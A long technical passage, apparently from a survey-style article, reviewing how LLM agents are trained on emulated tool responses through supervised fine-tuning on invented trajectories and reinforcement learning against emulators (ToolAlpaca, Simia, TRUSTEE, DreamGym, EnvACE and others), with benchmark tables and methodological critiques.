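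The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dedicated training, because the two emulators come from different base models. A fairer control would be the 397-billion-parameter model before its emulator training. It scored 54.74 on AgentWorldBench, about four points more than Qwen3.6-Plus, so it might also have trained a better agent. Testing GPT-5.4 as an emulator would also be informative, since it nearly matched the dedicated emulator on the benchmark. If GPT-5.4 trained agents equally well, developers could skip training an emulator.

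Dedicated training isn't enough either. The same Qwen emulator barely helped agents on emulated tool servers until the team added control instructions. The scenarios for the OpenClaw tasks already included an initial state. *Qwen-AgentWorld* concludes that the benefit to agents depends on giving the emulator enough detail about that state.

### Cost, unseen tools and ageing

A dedicated emulator shifts much of the work to the start of a project. At 200 requests each, MirrorAPI's 7,500 APIs would have required about 1.5 million real calls, slightly more than the 1.3 million rounds in the large reinforcement learning run estimated earlier. Recording on this scale makes sense if the emulator will serve several training runs, or if the real tools are safe to call once but too slow to use in every run. GTM avoids the real calls by training on examples written by a language model, so its responses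 are only as accurate as that model.

The compute and time needed to run an emulator depend on the model's size and how much it reasons. GTM responded in about half a second on a single GPU. The largest Qwen emulator needs far more hardware and writes a long chain of reasoning before each response. The 35-billion-parameter version takes less compute and scored only 2.3 points lower on AgentWorldBench, but the OpenClaw experiment didn't include it.

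Training a model to emulate tools may also make it a better agent, which would offset some of the training cost. The Qwen Team used reinforcement learning to train a 35-billion-parameter model to predict responses, then tested it as an agent without further training. Its score rose from 62.3 to 71.3 on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard and from 33.3 to 39.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line tasks. The model also got better at predicting the result of a command before running it, which can help an agent choose a different command when it expects one to fail. The accuracy of these predictions rose from 69.9 to 78.3 percent.

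Smaller emulators are especially weak on tools they did not see in training. Ren and colleagues compared GTM's tools with more than 39,000 real tools from an MCP marketplace and found an overlap of a little over 20 percent. The tools GTM lacks include connections to services such as Slack, Discord and GitHub, which businesses are especially likely to want an agent to use. MirrorAPI's lower similarity on new APIs and the collapse in GTM's retrieval experiment suggest that developers should test an emulator on each new kind of tool before a long run. Qwen-AgentWorld did better on unfamiliar OpenClaw tasks, but it is much larger and had a description of each starting state.

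An emulator also goes out of date, because its weights reflect the services at the time its training data was recorded. If a shop renames a field from `price` to `unit_price`, a developer can update the documentation in the prompt, but the emulator may still use the old name because it was trained on hundreds of examples containing it. An agent trained on those responses would then look for a field that no longer exists. A live API would expose the problem with an error, but the emulator keeps returning well-formed responses in the old format.

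When a real service changes, developers can fine-tune the emulator on new recordings, and MirrorAPI-Cache suggests that this needn't damage what the emulator has already learned. They would first have to notice the change, for example by regularly sending a small sample of calls to the real service and comparing the responses. They would also need to remove the outdated recordings from the training data, or the emulator might switch between the old and new formats.

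## Supervised training on invented trajectories

The simplest use of emulation ends before the agent's training begins. A strong language model writes complete trajectories, tool responses included, and the developer fine-tunes a smaller agent on them. If $z$ is the task, $a_t$ is everything the agent writes at step $t$ and $o_t$ is the response, training adjusts the agent's weights $\phi$ to minimize

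$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\sum_{t} \log p_\phi(a_t \mid z, a_1, o_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1})$$

The invented responses appear only as context, so a false one may do little harm if the agent reacts to it sensibly in its next step. A mistake in the agent's own turns is worse, because the new agent learns to repeat it.

### ToolAlpaca

ToolAlpaca, from 2023, is an early example. Tang and colleagues picked 500 entries from a public list of web APIs and used only each tool's name and short introduction. ChatGPT expanded these into full documentation, so it made up the details of the tools as well as their responses.

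ChatGPT then wrote ten requests for each tool and simulated its responses, while GPT-3.5 acted as the agent because it followed the required format more reliably. A filter removed attempts that had more than five steps, no relevant call, or unparseable output. Of the 3,938 remaining examples, 2,512 contain only one call, so state drift had little chance to occur.

One person checked 100 examples and found the tool's responses satisfactory in 92. The agent's actions and final answer, which the new agent learns to imitate, were accurate in only 80.

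The researchers fine-tuned two versions of Vicuna, an open model, and had GPT-4 judge them on tools that weren't in the training data. The table shows the percentage of tasks with both correct calls and a satisfactory answer.

| Model | Emulated tools | Real APIs |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, 7 billion parameters | 17.0 | 7.9 |
| The same after training | 60.0 | 55.3 |
| Vicuna, 13 billion parameters | 16.0 | 12.3 |
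| The same after training | 70.0 | 61.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 75.0 | 72.8 |

Most of the improvement carried over to real APIs. The trained models scored five to nine points lower on them, compared with two points lower for GPT-3.5, but each test had only about 100 tasks. Training on more tools also helped. With the same number of examples, the larger model scored 51 on a validation set after training on 10 tools and 70 after training on 400.

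### Kimi K2 and K2-Horizon

By 2025, developers were using this method to help train large commercial models. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, outlines a pipeline that starts with descriptions of more than 3,000 real MCP tools and more than 20,000 invented ones. A language model creates thousands of agents with different instructions and sets of tools, and writes tasks for them with explicit success criteria.

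An emulator then answers the agents' calls, updating a stored state after each one and varying the outcomes to include partial failures and unusual cases. A judge model keeps only the trajectories that meet the success criteria. This process produced tens of thousands of examples for supervised fine-tuning.

The Kimi team acknowledges that simulation has limited fidelity. For programming tasks, it therefore runs real code in sandboxes and checks the results with test suites. The team credits the combined data with significant gains in tool use, but its account of the pipeline gives no figures, so the emulator's share of those gains is unknown. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) lists Kimi K2 among five model families whose developers rely on synthetic data for agent training but neither release it nor fully explain how they made it.

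*K2-Horizon* (2026) gives a more open account. It comes from a team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, a different developer with a similarly named family of models. The team says live MCP servers were too unstable and limited the rate of calls, so it replaced them with a language model that uses the tool's documentation and the session history. Before responding, the model checks for missing arguments, invented arguments and wrong types. The team used the trajectories in mid-training, a stage between general pre-training and the final training on tasks.

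### The four steps of Simia-SFT

ToolAlpaca, Kimi K2 and K2-Horizon keep the agent and the emulator in separate roles. Simia-SFT, the supervised counterpart of Simia-RL, has one model write both sides in a single call. It needs existing trajectories, called seeds, as starting points.

1. **Filter the seeds.** A language model checks that each seed completes its task, that its reasoning and actions make sense, and that its format is correct.
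2. **Build the prompt.** The prompt contains the available tools, the policy rules, the required format and one seed. It asks for a completely new task that needs similar problem-solving, in a conversation of about the same length.
3. **Generate the trajectory.** The model writes the user's messages, the agent's reasoning and calls, and the tool responses until the task is complete. Repeated runs at a temperature of 1.0 produce different trajectories from the same seed.
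4. **Repair and check.** A program repairs the JSON and discards invalid trajectories, as described earlier, and converts the rest to the format the agent will use later.

Li and colleagues used GPT-5 and o4-mini to write trajectories. For customer service at an airline and a shop, they expanded about 5,000 seeds into 90,000 trajectories, or about 18 per seed. For office work, they expanded only 76 seeds into 30,000 trajectories, or almost 400 per seed.

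The customer-service seeds came from a Salesforce dataset described in *APIGen-MT*. Prabhakar, Liu and colleagues (2025) avoided writing whole conversations in one go because one invented detail can ruin everything after it, and because each turn depends on the results of earlier calls. They first created tasks with known correct actions, then had GPT-4o attempt them in the working code of tau-bench, the predecessor of Tau2-Bench. A program compared the final database and the agent's answers with the expected ones. This stage succeeded 67 percent of the time, and they discarded the failed attempts.

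Simia-SFT can't make that comparison, because an invented shop has no database. Its final checks cover only the form of a trajectory, so a well-formed conversation in which the agent refunds the wrong order would pass. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the accuracy of the content depends on the model that generates it.

### Results on customer-service tasks

The table shows scores on the airline and retail parts of Tau2-Bench. Salesforce trained its xLAM-2 models on its seeds and other tool-use data.

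| Model | Airline | Shop | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.0 | 60.4 | 54.2 |
| o4-mini | 57.0 | 69.3 | 63.2 |
| GPT-5 | 58.0 | 77.2 | 67.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 25.0 | 48.7 | 36.9 |
| The same after Simia-SFT | 56.0 | 61.7 | 58.9 |
| xLAM-2, 32 billion | 46.0 | 57.3 | 51.7 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 16.0 | 31.6 | 23.8 |
| The same, trained on the seeds alone | 22.7 | 48.7 | 35.7 |
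| The same after Simia-SFT | 46.7 | 51.9 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion, after Simia-SFT | 36.0 | 36.3 | 36.2 |
| xLAM-2, 8 billion | 37.3 | 52.1 | 44.7 |

The 32-billion-parameter model beat GPT-4o by 4.7 points. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 13.6 points higher when trained with invented trajectories than with the seeds alone. Almost all of this gain came from the airline tasks, where its score doubled, while its score on the shop tasks rose by only 3.2 points. The seeds include about 1,500 trajectories for the airline and 3,500 for the shop, so invented data may help most where recordings are scarce.

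The seeds-only model is also a weak baseline. Both models used the same training settings, so the one with 18 times as much data also received far more weight updates. Results against xLAM-2 were mixed. With 32 billion parameters, Simia-SFT scored 7.2 points higher, but xLAM-2-8B, which is built on Llama 3.1, scored 8.5 points higher than the Llama model trained on Simia's data.

Results on reliability are mixed too. The larger Simia model solved 61.7 percent of shop tasks in a single attempt but only 38.6 percent in all three attempts. A 70-billion-parameter xLAM-2 model solved 63.2 percent in a single attempt and 46.5 percent in all three. On airline tasks, the Simia model was more reliable, solving 46 percent in all three attempts, compared with 34 percent for the xLAM-2 model.

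### The comparison at equal size

To compare the kinds of data fairly, Li and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on equal numbers of seeds and invented trajectories, about 5,000 of each for customer service.

| Test | Agent in the seeds | Seeds | Result at equal size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tau2-Bench | GPT-4o | about 5,000 | Invented data better |
| AgentBench (web and computer tasks) | GPT-4 | 668 | About the same |
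| OfficeBench | o4-mini | 76 | About the same |

When trained on more invented trajectories, the model outperformed the one trained on seeds. This gain shows the value of more data, since the comparison included no equally large set of real trajectories.

The equal-size results apply to expanding a set of recordings. They provide little evidence about services that nobody has recorded, so they don't show that emulated experience is as good as real experience in general. The "real" environments are benchmarks, and the customer-service seeds came from the same kind of coded airline and shop that the test uses. Each invented trajectory was written with one such seed in view, so it could copy the real tools' field names and typical responses.

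The writer's prompt further complicates the office comparison. It asks for tasks that combine several applications, as the test does, while each seed uses only one, so the invented data was closer to the test. The prompt also warns against common mistakes, such as opening a file without first listing the folder, so the invented data contained human advice about the work.

### Learning from a stronger model

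The largest difficulty is that different models generated the two datasets. Training a model on a stronger model's output, called distillation, usually improves it regardless of where the tool responses come from. In the customer-service seeds, the agent was GPT-4o, which scores 54.2 on Tau2-Bench. The invented trajectories came from GPT-5 and o4-mini, which score 67.6 and 63.2. The best Simia model scores between GPT-4o and the other two, as one would expect if its gains came mainly from better examples.

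Li and colleagues argue that their method differs from ordinary distillation because it creates new tasks and enforces a correct structure. But another of their experiments shows how much the choice of writer matters. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on 15,000 trajectories from each writer. The table compares those results with the same model's scores after training on other data.

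| Training data | Airline | Shop | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.0 | 11.4 | 14.7 |
| About 5,000 seeds | 22.0 | 38.7 | 30.4 |
| 15,000 trajectories by o4-mini | 20.0 | 28.7 | 24.4 |
| 15,000 trajectories by GPT-5 | 30.0 | 40.2 | 35.1 |
| Full set of 90,000 | 39.3 | 40.9 | 40.1 |

Training on 15,000 invented trajectories written by o4-mini gave worse results than training on 5,000 seeds. If o4-mini had written all the data, the seeds would probably have done better in the equal-size comparison.

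As agents, GPT-5 and o4-mini are 4.4 points apart, but the models trained on their data are almost 11 points apart, so distillation of the agent's skill can't fully explain the difference. GPT-5 may also have invented more varied tasks or more consistent responses. On OfficeBench, data from GPT-5 and o4-mini gave nearly equal results, with o4-mini's about one point ahead.

A clean test would have GPT-5 attempt the same tasks in the working environment and with an emulator, then train one agent on each set of trajectories. The closest results come from methods with a separate emulator. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text-based world models, cites two cases in which emulated trajectories matched a similar amount of real data. In one of them, *From Word to World*, 1,000 emulated trajectories gave similar results to 1,000 real ones.

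That emulator was unusually accurate, though, because Li and colleagues had trained it on tens of thousands of real trajectories. In the science game, it predicted 98.6 percent of the responses exactly. GPT-5 predicted 13.1 percent with instructions alone and 49.4 percent with three examples in its prompt. Exact matching is a strict measure, but the gap between the two models suggests that the result doesn't transfer to an emulator that is only prompted. GPT-5's improvement with examples also shows why including a seed in the prompt is so useful.

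### When one model writes both sides

A real service has no access to the agent's thoughts. If $r_t$ is the agent's private reasoning before the call $c_t$, and $s_{t-1}$ is the service's state, then

$$p(o_t \mid s_{t-1}, c_t, r_t) = p(o_t \mid s_{t-1}, c_t)$$

When one model writes the whole trajectory, it has the agent's reasoning in its context as it writes each tool response, and it can make the response suit the call it plans to write next. For example, if the agent's reasoning assumes that a customer has a gold membership, the model is likely to produce a record with a gold membership. An agent trained on many such examples may learn that its guesses turn out to be right and stop checking them.

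The calls and responses also fit each other too neatly. A search for an evening flight returns one at an acceptable price, and a search for a file finds it under the expected name. Simia's prompts encourage this by asking for a conversation about as long as the seed, which leaves little room for a detour. Success bias adds to the problem. Emulated services can also contain too little data to confuse the agent. In *K2-Horizon*, language models asked to invent a starting state wrote simplistic ones of a single line, but produced richer ones when they drew on web searches. An agent trained only on folders with one file gets no practice choosing among several similar files.

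Giving the agent and the emulator separate roles helps, because the emulator can then answer without seeing the agent's reasoning. ToolAlpaca's examples include invalid actions and wrong parameters, and Kimi K2's emulator adds partial failures on purpose. Even so, the finished data is what *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* calls a fixed snapshot of what the simulator covers. An agent trained on it will make mistakes that the writer didn't. The customer-service seeds average seven tool calls, so if the agent departs from the writer's behaviour in 5 percent of its calls, then in about 30 percent of such tasks it will reach a situation for which it has no example.

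Another approach is to run the calls before writing the task. In *Execution-First Synthetic Tool-Use Trace Generation for LLM Agents* (Ouajdi, Papotti and colleagues, 2026), a language model plans a workflow of up to six steps, and a program fills in compatible tools and executes them. A model then writes a user request that the calls would satisfy, along with the agent's reasoning and answer. This avoids invented responses, but it keeps only workflows that ran successfully, so the agent still sees few failures.

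Agents gave better final answers when Ouajdi and colleagues left the reasoning in these examples out of the training loss and trained only on the rest of the agent's output. This may be because the model wrote the reasoning for calls that had already worked, so the reasoning contained none of the doubt an agent needs before a call returns its result.

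## Reinforcement learning against an emulator

In reinforcement learning, the agent makes its own calls and the emulator answers each one as it arrives. This lets the agent practise recovering from its own mistakes, which it can't do when trained on finished trajectories. However, the agent also learns from the emulator's incorrect responses.

### One training step

The figures in this outline come from TRUSTEE, which repeats the step 200 times.

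1. The training program takes 16 tasks. In TRUSTEE a language model writes them on the spot, while Simia-RL takes them from existing datasets.
2. The agent attempts each task eight times. Whenever it writes a tool call, the program sends the call to the emulator, adds the response to the conversation and lets the agent continue.
3. A judge reads each finished trajectory and gives it a reward.
4. GRPO compares the eight rewards for each task and adjusts the agent's weights. The next step needs new attempts, because the agent now behaves differently.

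Let $\pi_\phi$ be the agent's policy and $z$ the task. The probability of a trajectory $\tau$ is a product of the agent's choices and the emulator's responses:

$$p(\tau) = \prod_t \pi_\phi(a_t \mid z, a_1, \hat{o}_1, \dots, \hat{o}_{t-1})\ \text{Model}_\theta(\hat{o}_t \mid d, h_t, c_t)$$

The emulator's factors don't depend on the agent's weights $\phi$, so they drop out of the formula for the update:

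$$\nabla_\phi\, \mathbb{E}[R(\tau)] = \mathbb{E}\Big[R(\tau) \sum_t \nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(a_t \mid z, a_1, \hat{o}_1, \dots, \hat{o}_{t-1})\Big]$$

GRPO uses the advantage in place of the raw reward $R(\tau)$. The agent never learns to imitate the emulator's text, but the emulator still determines which situations the agent reaches. GRPO averages over emulated trajectories, so the update improves the agent's results in the emulated service. Its results in the real service improve only where the same choices succeed in both.

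A coded environment can check its database to see whether the agent succeeded. Most emulated services have no database, so a language model has to judge success from the transcript. In Simia-RL, o4-mini writes the responses and also gives a reward of 0 or 1. Its prompt for office tasks includes an instruction not to accept the agent's claim that the task is finished. For airline and shop tasks, an agent that satisfies the customer but breaks company policy should get 0. These instructions can't correct a false response. If o4-mini wrongly confirmed a refund during the attempt, it treats that confirmation as evidence of success when it assigns the reward.

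### Keeping attempts comparable

Random differences between emulated responses can distort the rewards within a GRPO group. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* describes SynthAgent, which reduces this problem by giving each task a shared table of earlier calls and responses. The emulator reads the table before answering and reuses a response if the new call means the same as an old one. Each task has its own tools, about four on average, and the table holds about 30 entries after training, so it fits in the prompt. But the table identifies a call only by its tool and arguments, so a balance check after a transfer could match the one before it and return the old balance, as with the simple cache described earlier.

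SynthAgent's reward also gives partial credit:

$$R = F \times \frac{S + Q}{2}$$

Here $S$ is the share of subgoals the agent completed and $Q$ is the share of necessary questions it asked the user. $F$ is 0 if the agent did something forbidden, such as rebooting a server during a database repair, and 1 otherwise. Partial credit makes it less likely that all attempts in a group get the same reward, in which case the agent learns nothing from them.

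The table gives the scores of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 agent after different kinds of training. Each training run also included about 4,000 mathematics and search problems.

| Training | Airline | Telephone company | Shop | Berkeley, multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0 | 8.8 | 32.5 | 28.1 |
| Mathematics and search only | 22.0 | 26.1 | 38.2 | 37.9 |
| With emulated tasks, all details given | 22.0 | 28.9 | 35.3 | 39.1 |
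| With emulated tasks, details withheld | 34.5 | 38.2 | 57.2 | 42.6 |

Emulated tool tasks helped a great deal when the agent had to ask the user for missing information, but added almost nothing when the opening request contained every detail. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from practice asking questions, which depends more on the simulated user than on the emulated tools. Using a tool emulator with 235 billion parameters instead of 30 billion didn't produce a better agent.

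### Simia-RL

Li and colleagues directly compared emulated and real training. They first fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 agent on invented office trajectories. They then trained it further on tasks involving one application, either in the real OfficeBench environment or with o4-mini as the emulator, and tested it on tasks involving two or three.

| Training | Two applications | Three applications |
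|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 57.8 | 27.3 |
| Followed by real environment | 60.8 | 28.6 |
| Followed by emulator | 64.7 | 34.5 |

The percentages are consistent with tests of about 51 and 55 tasks. If so, training in the emulator beat training in the real environment by about two tasks on the first test and three on the second. These results are good evidence that emulated training did no harm here, but they only weakly support the claim that it was better.

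As an agent, o4-mini solves 86.3 percent of the two-application tasks and 70.9 percent of the three-application tasks, so as the emulator it could pass on some of its skill through its responses, which a real office program cannot do. The explanation about the lunch break, described earlier, may be an example. If the real run used OfficeBench's own checks instead of o4-mini's verdicts, the difference in scoring may have contributed too.

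The gains on Tau2-Bench were small. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 agent rose from 46.7 to 49.0 on airline tasks and from 51.9 to 52.9 on shop tasks. The smaller Qwen2.5 agent gained two to three points on each. Li and colleagues did not compare these results with training in the benchmark's own environment, because that environment also needs a simulated user.

### TRUSTEE's curriculum

TRUSTEE trains agents without existing tasks or a stronger model's trajectories. Qwen3-8B writes the tasks, simulates the user, emulates the tools and judges the attempts. Tang and colleagues used TRUSTEE to train three agents, one of which was another copy of Qwen3-8B.

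Because the model writes new tasks at every step, the program can adjust their difficulty to the agent. It keeps a difficulty level $D$ between 1 and 100 and updates it from the average reward $\bar{r}$ of the last batch, where each attempt earns −1, 0 or 1:

$$D_{\text{next}} = \begin{cases} D + 3 & \text{if } \bar{r} > 0.5 \\ D - 3 & \text{if } \bar{r} < 0 \\ D & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

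Higher levels have more tools to choose from, longer conversations, vaguer requests and less knowledgeable users. The agent's instructions shrink from several paragraphs to "You are a helpful assistant." At first the judge checks only whether the agent met the user's goal, but later it also penalizes invented facts, redundant calls and inefficiency. To keep the tasks varied, the program has a 50 percent chance of choosing some of these settings at random from the levels reached so far.

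The average can hide a poor mix of tasks. If the agent always succeeds on half the tasks in a batch and always fails on the other half, $\bar{r}$ is 0 and the difficulty stays the same, but no group produces a learning signal.

Even the hardest tasks are short. They expect no more than three tool calls, so state drift has little time to develop.

### What the 8-billion-parameter agent learned

The table compares TRUSTEE with other ways of training Qwen3-8B. ToolRL and Tool-N1 use existing examples with known correct calls. EnvScaler and Agent World Model use coded environments. Tang and colleagues tested the released versions of Agent World Model and Simia-RL, so there are no training times for these two.

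| Training | Berkeley, multi-turn | Airline | Shop | Telephone company | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.9 | 24.0 | 43.0 | 15.8 | |
| ToolRL | 41.3 | 22.0 | 16.7 | 14.0 | 21 |
| Tool-N1 | 44.4 | 28.0 | 36.8 | 10.5 | 20 |
| EnvScaler | 44.5 | 24.0 | 42.1 | 8.8 | 170 |
| Agent World Model | 39.8 | 30.0 | 36.8 | 12.3 | |
| Simia-RL | 2.0 | 38.0 | 35.1 | 3.5 | |
| TRUSTEE | 46.4 | 26.0 | 45.6 | 17.5 | 30 |

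With about 800 test tasks, the multi-turn gain of 6.5 points is roughly 2.6 standard errors, so the choice of test tasks alone is unlikely to explain it. The customer-service gains correspond to about one airline task, three shop tasks and two telephone tasks, and could easily be due to chance. For the smaller Qwen3-4B, EnvScaler scored higher than TRUSTEE on multi-turn tasks (38.8 against 35.6) but took 140 hours instead of 31.

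Training runs can also differ by chance, and the ablation study suggests these differences are large. When Tang and colleagues fixed every aspect of difficulty at its highest level, the agent scored 41.5 on multi-turn tasks. It scored 27.4 when they fixed only the number of tools at its highest level, and 32.8 when they did the same with only the type of user. Making one aspect harder shouldn't hurt the score more than making all of them harder, so either the aspects interact in a strange way or single runs vary a lot.

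All 16 altered versions of TRUSTEE scored below the default, and four scored below the untrained agent. For example, increasing the difficulty step to 10 gave a score of 38.8. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the method is sensitive to its settings, which would matter to a developer applying it to new tools. Because of the cost, they didn't repeat the runs.

### How reliable the 8-billion-parameter judge was

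DeepSeek-V4-Pro rated TRUSTEE's other roles as well as its emulated tools. The simulated user scored 4.64 out of 5, task writing 4.54, the final reward 3.90 and tool emulation 3.77. The two lowest-rated roles matter most for learning to use tools.

Tang and colleagues also tested the judge on 410 trajectories, most of them with a known correct answer. Its verdict was right 87 percent of the time. It accepted 93 percent of the correct attempts, but 28 percent of the attempts it accepted were wrong according to an automatic scorer. Some of these apparent mistakes may be the scorer's, since a manual check of 20 attempts the scorer had rejected found ten to be correct. The test data centres on individual tool calls, so it offers little evidence about longer conversations.

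### Whether an equally strong emulator can teach

It may seem odd that a model can improve by practising with a copy of itself. Tang and colleagues divide the agent's improvement into two parts:

$$\Delta J = \text{Gain}_{\text{transfer}} + \text{Gain}_{\text{structure}}$$

The first part comes from a stronger model's knowledge and should be close to zero when both models are the same. The second comes from how the environment's prompts and roles are set up. The paper gives three reasons why this second part can be positive: the emulator has privileged knowledge, judging an attempt is easier than completing the task, and the prompts create situations that the model would rarely produce unprompted, such as a confused beginner with a vague request.

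The second reason is sensible, but the formal argument for it is weak. It relies on the judge's verdicts having lower entropy (less randomness) than the agent's attempts, but a judge that approves everything has zero entropy and gives the agent nothing to learn from. The measured accuracy of 87 percent is better support, because verdicts that are right most of the time can improve the agent on average.

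The rise in the multi-turn score shows that an agent can learn something from training against a copy, unless the rise was due to chance. The training may mostly have made the agent more consistent at things it could already do, such as checking arguments or asking for a missing date. The agent can't learn how an unfamiliar booking system behaves from an equally strong emulator if neither model has that information and the prompt doesn't provide it.

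### Practice with stateful tools

TRUSTEE's usual tools mostly look things up. Training with tools from EnvScaler, which keep records between calls, was less useful, even though their emulation got a higher rating. After training with them, Qwen3-8B-Base scored 1.0 instead of 7.9 on the multi-turn part of the Berkeley leaderboard, and 9 and 21 points lower on the two single-turn parts.

Tang and colleagues suggest that, besides the smaller set of tools, the greater difficulty of stateful tools may be to blame. The emulated state may also have drifted in ways the judge missed. A run with an equally small set of stateless tools would help separate these explanations.

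### Why Simia-RL scored so low as a baseline

An untrained Qwen3-8B scored 39.9 on the Berkeley multi-turn tasks, but the released Simia-RL agent scored 2.0. The low score isn't specific to Tang and colleagues' setup, since *EnvACE* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.5 for an 8-billion-parameter agent from the same project. But on Tau2-Bench, that agent scored 51.0 on airline tasks and 49.3 on shop tasks, close to Li and colleagues' own results.

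The agent seems to have specialized in the airline and shop tasks it practised on. It also had the highest score in Xu and colleagues' table, 86.5, on questions where the right answer is to call no tool. This would fit an agent that often writes no call, or writes calls in a format the test can't read. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the agent on 90,000 invented trajectories before reinforcement learning, so either stage could have caused the narrowing. The low score is a warning about training on two narrow services, but it doesn't show that emulated responses make poor training material.

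### DreamGym

TRUSTEE and Simia-RL use general-purpose models as emulators. *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes DreamGym, a system from Meta that first fine-tunes its emulator on recordings. For each recorded step, a language model writes an explanation of why the action led to the result. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model then learns to write both the explanation and the result.

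During training, this emulator reads the task, the history and a few similar steps from a store of past experience. It reasons about the agent's action, writes what the agent sees next, and gives a reward of 1 at the end if the task is complete. The store starts with real recordings and grows as the agent practises, so later responses can draw on earlier emulated ones. For web pages, the emulator writes a clean list of the items on the page instead of the underlying code.

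DreamGym selects tasks individually, which avoids the weakness of TRUSTEE's batch average. For $n$ attempts with rewards $r_1$ to $r_n$ and average $\bar{r}$, a task's value is

$$V = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (r_i - \bar{r})^2$$

With rewards of 0 and 1, $V$ is zero when every attempt has the same outcome and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when exactly half succeed. The emulator then writes harder variations of the tasks with the highest $V$.

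Chen and colleagues trained three agents with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows their average success rates in an online shop (WebShop), the household game ALFWorld and a set of realistic websites (WebArena). A real step is one action and its result in the real environment.

| Training | Real steps | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 20,000 | 33.3 | 67.2 | 6.3 |
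| GRPO, real environment | 80,000 | 64.4 | 72.0 | 6.5 |
| GRPO, DreamGym | 0 | 63.8 | 66.5 | 11.7 |
| GRPO, DreamGym then real | 5,000 | 72.5 | 74.4 | 11.6 |

The zero refers only to the agent's own steps. The emulator had already learned from recordings of the real environments, and it was much less useful when trained on few recordings. With 10,000 recorded steps, it could train an agent to just over 50 percent in WebShop.

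Chen and colleagues describe purely emulated training as on par with real training, which is fair for WebShop. In ALFWorld, however, all three agents scored 3 to 9 points lower after emulated training than after real training, and on average they did no better than after supervised training.

Reinforcement learning directly on WebArena is hard because the benchmark is slow and has no reliable way to reset its websites. Emulated training nearly doubled the success rate on WebArena and took a third to a fifth of the time. The paper's text gives success rates above 30 percent, but its results table lists 9.1 to 14.5 percent for agents trained only in DreamGym.

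Removing the emulator's explanations lowered the success rate from 63.9 to 55.8 percent in WebShop and from 13.3 to 7.3 percent in WebArena. Removing the new tasks had a similar effect, and removing the store of experience had a smaller one.

### Emulated practice before real practice

The last row of the table is the most useful for a developer with limited access to a real service. After emulated training, 5,000 real steps gave better average results in WebShop and ALFWorld than 80,000 real steps alone. With PPO, the average rose from 64.1 to 67.9 in WebShop but only from 67.0 to 67.4 in ALFWorld. Across the two environments, agents with emulated training scored higher in nine of 12 comparisons and slightly lower in the other three. In WebArena, the extra real steps added nothing under GRPO and about one point under PPO.

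A warm-up with an emulator makes sense because the agent can cheaply learn basic habits, such as narrowing a search before choosing a product. Real practice can then correct the details that the emulator got wrong.

*From Word to World*, by Li and colleagues (a different team from Simia's), also reports that trained emulators can make an agent's learning more efficient. It concludes that the benefit depends on how complex the environment is and how well the recordings cover the agent's behaviour. Good coverage is hard to maintain in reinforcement learning, because the agent's behaviour keeps moving away from the recordings.

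An emulator's accuracy alone doesn't explain when training against it works. In *From Word to World*, ALFWorld was much easier to emulate than WebShop, yet DreamGym's agents came closer to the results of real training in WebShop than in ALFWorld. The two projects used different emulators, so the comparison is loose, but the kind of error an emulator makes may also matter. A shopping agent can learn to compare products from an invented catalogue, but a household agent learns nothing useful from practising commands the game doesn't support.

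### EnvACE: one model in both roles

EnvACE uses one model as both agent and emulator. The model writes a tool call, then switches roles and writes the tool's response, which it reads before choosing its next action. Xu and colleagues call this world rehearsal. A checking program or a separate judge model scores the finished trajectory, and training updates the model in both roles.

The two roles have separate baselines. If $R_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, an output written in role $k$ gets the advantage

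$$A_{i,k} = R_i - \mu_k$$

where $\mu_k$ is the average reward over all outputs in that role. Suppose one attempt succeeds after two calls and another fails after six. Two of the eight emulated responses then belong to the success, so their baseline is 0.25. The agent's outputs also include a final answer in each attempt, so three of ten belong to the success and the baseline is 0.3.

This reward doesn't measure whether the emulated responses are accurate. Training makes every response in a successful attempt more likely, including a false one that made the task easier. An emulator with fixed weights may be too agreeable, but training an emulator with this reward can make it more agreeable over time.

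The 8-billion-parameter agent improved on tests with real environments. Its score rose from 44.0 to 46.0 on the Berkeley leaderboard, from 30.0 to 36.7 on Tau2-Bench, and from 11.4 to 16.0 on VitaBench, which tests tasks such as food delivery and travel booking. Its average of 32.9 was one point higher than that of an EnvScaler agent of the same size. Smaller models gained less. The 4-billion-parameter agent's average rose by 0.6, and its score on the Berkeley multi-turn tasks fell from 37.3 to 29.6. A small model may not be able to emulate long sessions well enough to learn from them.

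These results also bear on the argument about equally strong emulators. In EnvACE, the agent and the emulator work from the same conversation, so the emulated responses can't reveal a hidden goal as they can in TRUSTEE. The gains suggest an agent can improve without such hints. But the agent still had some outside help from the judge, a larger model with 30 billion parameters.

After training, the agent can rehearse a task several times before attempting it for real. It reviews each rehearsal, writes a short summary of what it learned and uses the summary in the real attempt. Xu and colleagues found that a moderate number of rehearsals improved the results. Rehearsal could be valuable for actions that are hard to undo, as long as the emulated responses resemble the real ones.

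### Learning to predict before learning to act

*Qwen-AgentWorld* describes another way to combine the roles. A 35-billion-parameter model learned to predict recorded tool responses through reinforcement learning. Unlike EnvACE, this method rewards the model for matching what a real environment returned. The model made no tool calls during this training, yet it improved on all seven agent benchmarks.

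| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command line) | 33.25 | 39.55 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software engineering) | 64.5 | 67.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 42.2 | 47.4 |
| WideSearch, correct items (web search) | 33.4 | 46.2 |
| Claw-Eval (everyday computer tasks) | 53.6 | 64.9 |
| QwenClawBench (everyday computer tasks) | 39.8 | 49.4 |
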